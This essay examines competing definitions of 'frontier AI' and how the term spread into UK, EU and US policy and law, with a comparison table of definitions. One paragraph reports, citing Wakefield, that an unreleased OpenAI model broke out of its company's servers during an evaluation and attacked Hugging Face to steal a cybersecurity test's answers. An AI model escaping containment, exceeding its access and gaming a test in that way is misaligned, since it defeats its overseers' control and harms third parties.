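Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, said in 2023 that "frontier AI" was useful as a purely relative term for systems more advanced than nearly all others at a given time. Garfinkel preferred "high-risk" for systems that pose a particular level of risk, and noted that the two groups would not match exactly. This is a good case for keeping the word "frontier", because people need a name for the leading models, and one that implies nothing about danger can't mislead them about it. Garfinkel was also wary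 of language suggesting that AI becomes catastrophic at a single identifiable threshold, and a relative term avoids that suggestion.

A model that trails the leaders can still do harm, and it may reach many more people, so its rank is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a similar worry around the time of the launch. Zakrzewski and Tiku report that he had no objection to Llama 2, which Meta had just made freely available, but saw "catastrophic dangers" in openly releasing more advanced models. The founding definition would exclude a later open model that became dangerous while still trailing its rivals, even though anyone could download it.

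A model's rank can also change without any change in its abilities. GPT-5.2 stopped meeting the 12-month definition overnight, though it could still do the same harm as the day before.

Defenders of the focus on leading models reply that new abilities usually appear there first, when people know least about them. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a term for the models for that reason, and Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls their emergent abilities "powerful and unpredictable". Wakefield recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Outsiders could not have discovered that behaviour in advance because they did not have the model.

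This is a strong reason to test the newest models first and most thoroughly, but it doesn't justify ignoring them once better ones arrive, or smaller developers that catch up later. Sexton, too, wants regulators to manage risks from both frontier and non-frontier AI.

The 12-month definition mentions danger but does not identify dangerous models, because it does not say what level of ability is dangerous. Wakefield quotes the definition and concludes that a frontier model must be "both dangerous and strategically consequential", but a model can qualify on ordinary benchmarks alone. Even the Forum's "high-risk capability assessments" only compare models with one another. A model could qualify by outperforming every year-old model on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, yet still know too little to help anyone build one. Another could know enough to be dangerous and fail to qualify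 because an older model scored higher.

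## How far did the definition influence policy and law?

The founding definition seems to have influenced governments' vocabulary more than their laws. By May 2024, the UK government, the countries at the Bletchley summit and the companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul had all defined frontier AI in similar terms. The European Union had written a similar comparison into its AI Act. But when lawmakers needed a test that developers could apply, they mostly chose a threshold of training compute.

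### From "exceed" to "match or exceed"

The UK government made the main change to the wording. Its introduction to the Bletchley meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the best models of the day. It was first published on 25 September 2023, two months after the Forum's launch. In October, the government used the same definition in a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The countries at the summit adapted it in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies in Seoul then accepted another version, which appears in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The EU's AI Act uses the comparison with the best models to define "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for a model's developer.

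| Text | What it covers | Range of tasks | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding definition, July 2023 | "large-scale machine-learning models" | "a wide variety of tasks" | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "a wide variety of tasks" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
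| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, "including foundation models", plus some narrow AI | "a wide variety of tasks" | The same as in the UK paper |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" | "a wide variety of tasks" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI models | "a wide range of distinct tasks" | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" |

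All five texts require a model to be general and compare it with the most advanced models. Adding "match" lets the current leader qualify, since every model matches itself, but it doesn't settle which of the leader's close rivals also qualify.

The UK government interpreted the definition broadly, and its discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples of frontier AI. In its recommendations for the summit, the Gradient Institute (2023) combined the "match or exceed" wording with a requirement that a model could possess dangerous capabilities. It concluded that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, was frontier AI.

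The Bletchley Declaration also made danger part of the definition, but only for narrow AI. The UK's plan for the summit had covered narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering, but not "sub-frontier foundation models". The Declaration described general models and harmful narrow ones in a single sentence. Read strictly, that sentence requires even a narrow model to match or exceed the most advanced models, which is hard to apply to a tool that only designs proteins.

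The later changes are smaller. The Seoul version covers systems as well as models and drops "today's", which makes it clearer that the comparison changes over time. The EU's "recorded" suggests a comparison with measured capabilities, which would be easier to apply than the founding definition's "existing".

### Did governments borrow it?

The wording is the best evidence that UK officials drew on the Forum's definition. The UK's definition shares three phrases with it: "a wide variety of tasks", capabilities "present in" other models, and "most advanced". None of these appears in the White House's description of the models its July commitments covered, or in the definition Shevlane and colleagues had published in May. But Shevlane and colleagues had included models "close to" the best ones, and UK officials may have combined that looser standard with the Forum's vocabulary.

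The officials were also in contact with the Forum's founders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised the government's AI taskforce access to their models, and in early September the prime minister's representatives began talks about the summit with leading AI companies. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government acknowledged building on "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors". It didn't name the corporate actors, but the Forum is an obvious candidate.

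None of the four later definitions credits the Forum. The footnote to the discussion paper's definition refers to the government's own introduction, and the definitions in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and the AI Act give no source. This isn't strong evidence against borrowing, because declarations and laws rarely say where their wording came from.

A better reason for doubt is that the same UK department was using a danger-based definition that September. In April, the government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to test advanced models for risks. On 7 September, it renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Making Science Public found the same definition in a 10 July blog post by Markus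 Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The wording is almost identical, so there is stronger evidence that the government borrowed from these researchers than from the Forum.

The change of name was not meant to please industry either. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) attributed the name to the risks of more capable systems, and wanted a neutral body to test them so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". In a statement to Parliament on 19 September, the minister again referred to public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Six days later, the government published its introduction to the summit, which included the relative definition.

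The taskforce's publicity contains one possible trace of the Forum's wording. An announcement of appointments, which the University of Birmingham carried because one of its academics was joining, mentions "cutting-edge large-scale machine models". That looks like the Forum's "large-scale machine-learning models" without the word "learning", but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence of borrowing.

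Any influence on EU law was probably indirect. The EU took part in the Bletchley summit, and its negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act about five weeks later. The Act uses the phrase "match or exceed", which appears in the Bletchley Declaration but not in the founding definition. Any influence therefore most likely passed from the Forum to the UK government, and then through the Bletchley summit to the EU. All four founders signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so by then they had accepted the UK government's revision of their wording.

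The Forum probably supplied some of the phrases, but governments could have taken the idea from Shevlane and colleagues' paper or the White House commitments.

### Why the law turned to compute

A relative definition is good enough for deciding what a summit should discuss. It is much harder to base a legal duty on one, because a developer halfway through training can estimate the compute but can't know whether the finished model will match its rivals.

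The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, but Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Sexton explains that the European authorities can also adjust the threshold, or designate a model below it because of its capabilities.

The presumption can cover models that don't meet the definition. If a developer today trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4, about twice the threshold, the Act would presume that the model matched the most advanced ones. But if it performed no better than GPT-4, it would be 48 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index.

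In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also combined a test of dangerous capabilities with a compute threshold. It defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by whether they performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

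California legislators used 10^26 again in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to plan against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that most of the bill's supporters saw the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They were trying to regulate models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, which is close to the founding definition, except that "existing" was fixed as of 2024.

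Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. Both laws require developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their models' risks. Unlike the EU's law, neither lets officials designate a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities. When Sexton reviewed the laws in May 2026, the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models.

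### A fixed line and a moving field

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Sexton, at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and probably only a handful had passed 10^26. The projections for 2030 are 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26.

The EU's and California's thresholds would therefore have much the same effect by 2030. In 2025, California's higher threshold excluded most of the models that the EU's covered. On these projections, two-thirds of the models above the EU's threshold in 2030 would also be above California's, and many of them would be far behind the best models of the time.

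A relative definition avoids this build-up because older and weaker models drop out as the leaders improve. The list can still be long, and ten models met the 12-month definition in late 2026, but a model doesn't stay on it just because its developer once used a lot of compute.

A fixed threshold can also cover too little, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year. Ball also notes that many thresholds were designed before step-by-step reasoning models existed and would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

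The clearest example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released alongside the larger o1 in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models of this kind also perform better when they use more computation when answering, which a training-compute threshold doesn't include.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators can measure training compute consistently. Developers now generate much of their training data with other models, and the compute for that might or might not count. When a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, the repeated work might count twice. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use could count as training. Different states could answer these questions differently, and a developer could adjust how it counts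 compute to stay just below the threshold.

They concede that all of these questions can be answered. SB 53 already settles one by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute total. The more serious problem is that even a carefully counted total would be a poor measure of capability if training compute no longer explains most of the difference between models.

### Other ways to draw the line

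One alternative is to keep thresholds but make them easier to change. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) compared thresholds based on a developer's size, a model's cost, its capabilities and its effects on the world. They found training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but thought it worked best in combination with other measures. They also wanted a way to update any threshold. SB 53 partly provides this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, though the legislature would have to make the changes.

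Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, accepts compute as a workable stand-in for now, but wants a dynamic definition, ideally based on capabilities. Officials could then change the threshold with advice from the federal centre that tests AI models. He would give this power to the federal government so that developers face a single standard across the country.

This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would bring back the founding definition's problem of how to decide who is close enough to the frontier. Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier models has seven entries, each from a different company, including Mistral and DeepSeek, but he gives no test for inclusion.

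Lawmakers could instead regulate models that have shown particular dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that, because researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They also think that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, its developer has a reason not to look for one. This is a strong objection to using dangerous abilities to decide which developers a law covers, though regulators could still use them to decide what covered developers must do.

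Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the largest developers than their models. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks. American regulators often supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products change quickly and depend on how the whole firm behaves. Regulators can approve each drug individually because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

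Company-based rules could also cover risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or run many small models together as a powerful system. Small companies would escape the burden, and legislators could follow a firm's spending more easily than the details of its training methods.

But spending is also an imperfect stand-in. A developer that copied the leaders' methods cheaply could build a dangerous model for well under $1 billion. The figure would also need updating as the industry grew, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold. Their wording also has to specify which research counts, and it covers work on models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with abilities comparable to typical human cognition or better. This still requires generality,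 but it compares models with people instead of with other models.

California has adopted part of this approach. SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million. The law covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so it does not apply to high-revenue developers of smaller models.

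Three years after Bletchley, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a November white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, concluded that frontier AI "still lacks an agreed definition". It lists relative, danger-based and compute-based definitions, another that combines capability with size, and the view that the term is just hype. Ravindran and colleagues want India to choose the smallest model that can do a given job, so they have their own reasons to resist a definition that equates the frontier with the largest models.
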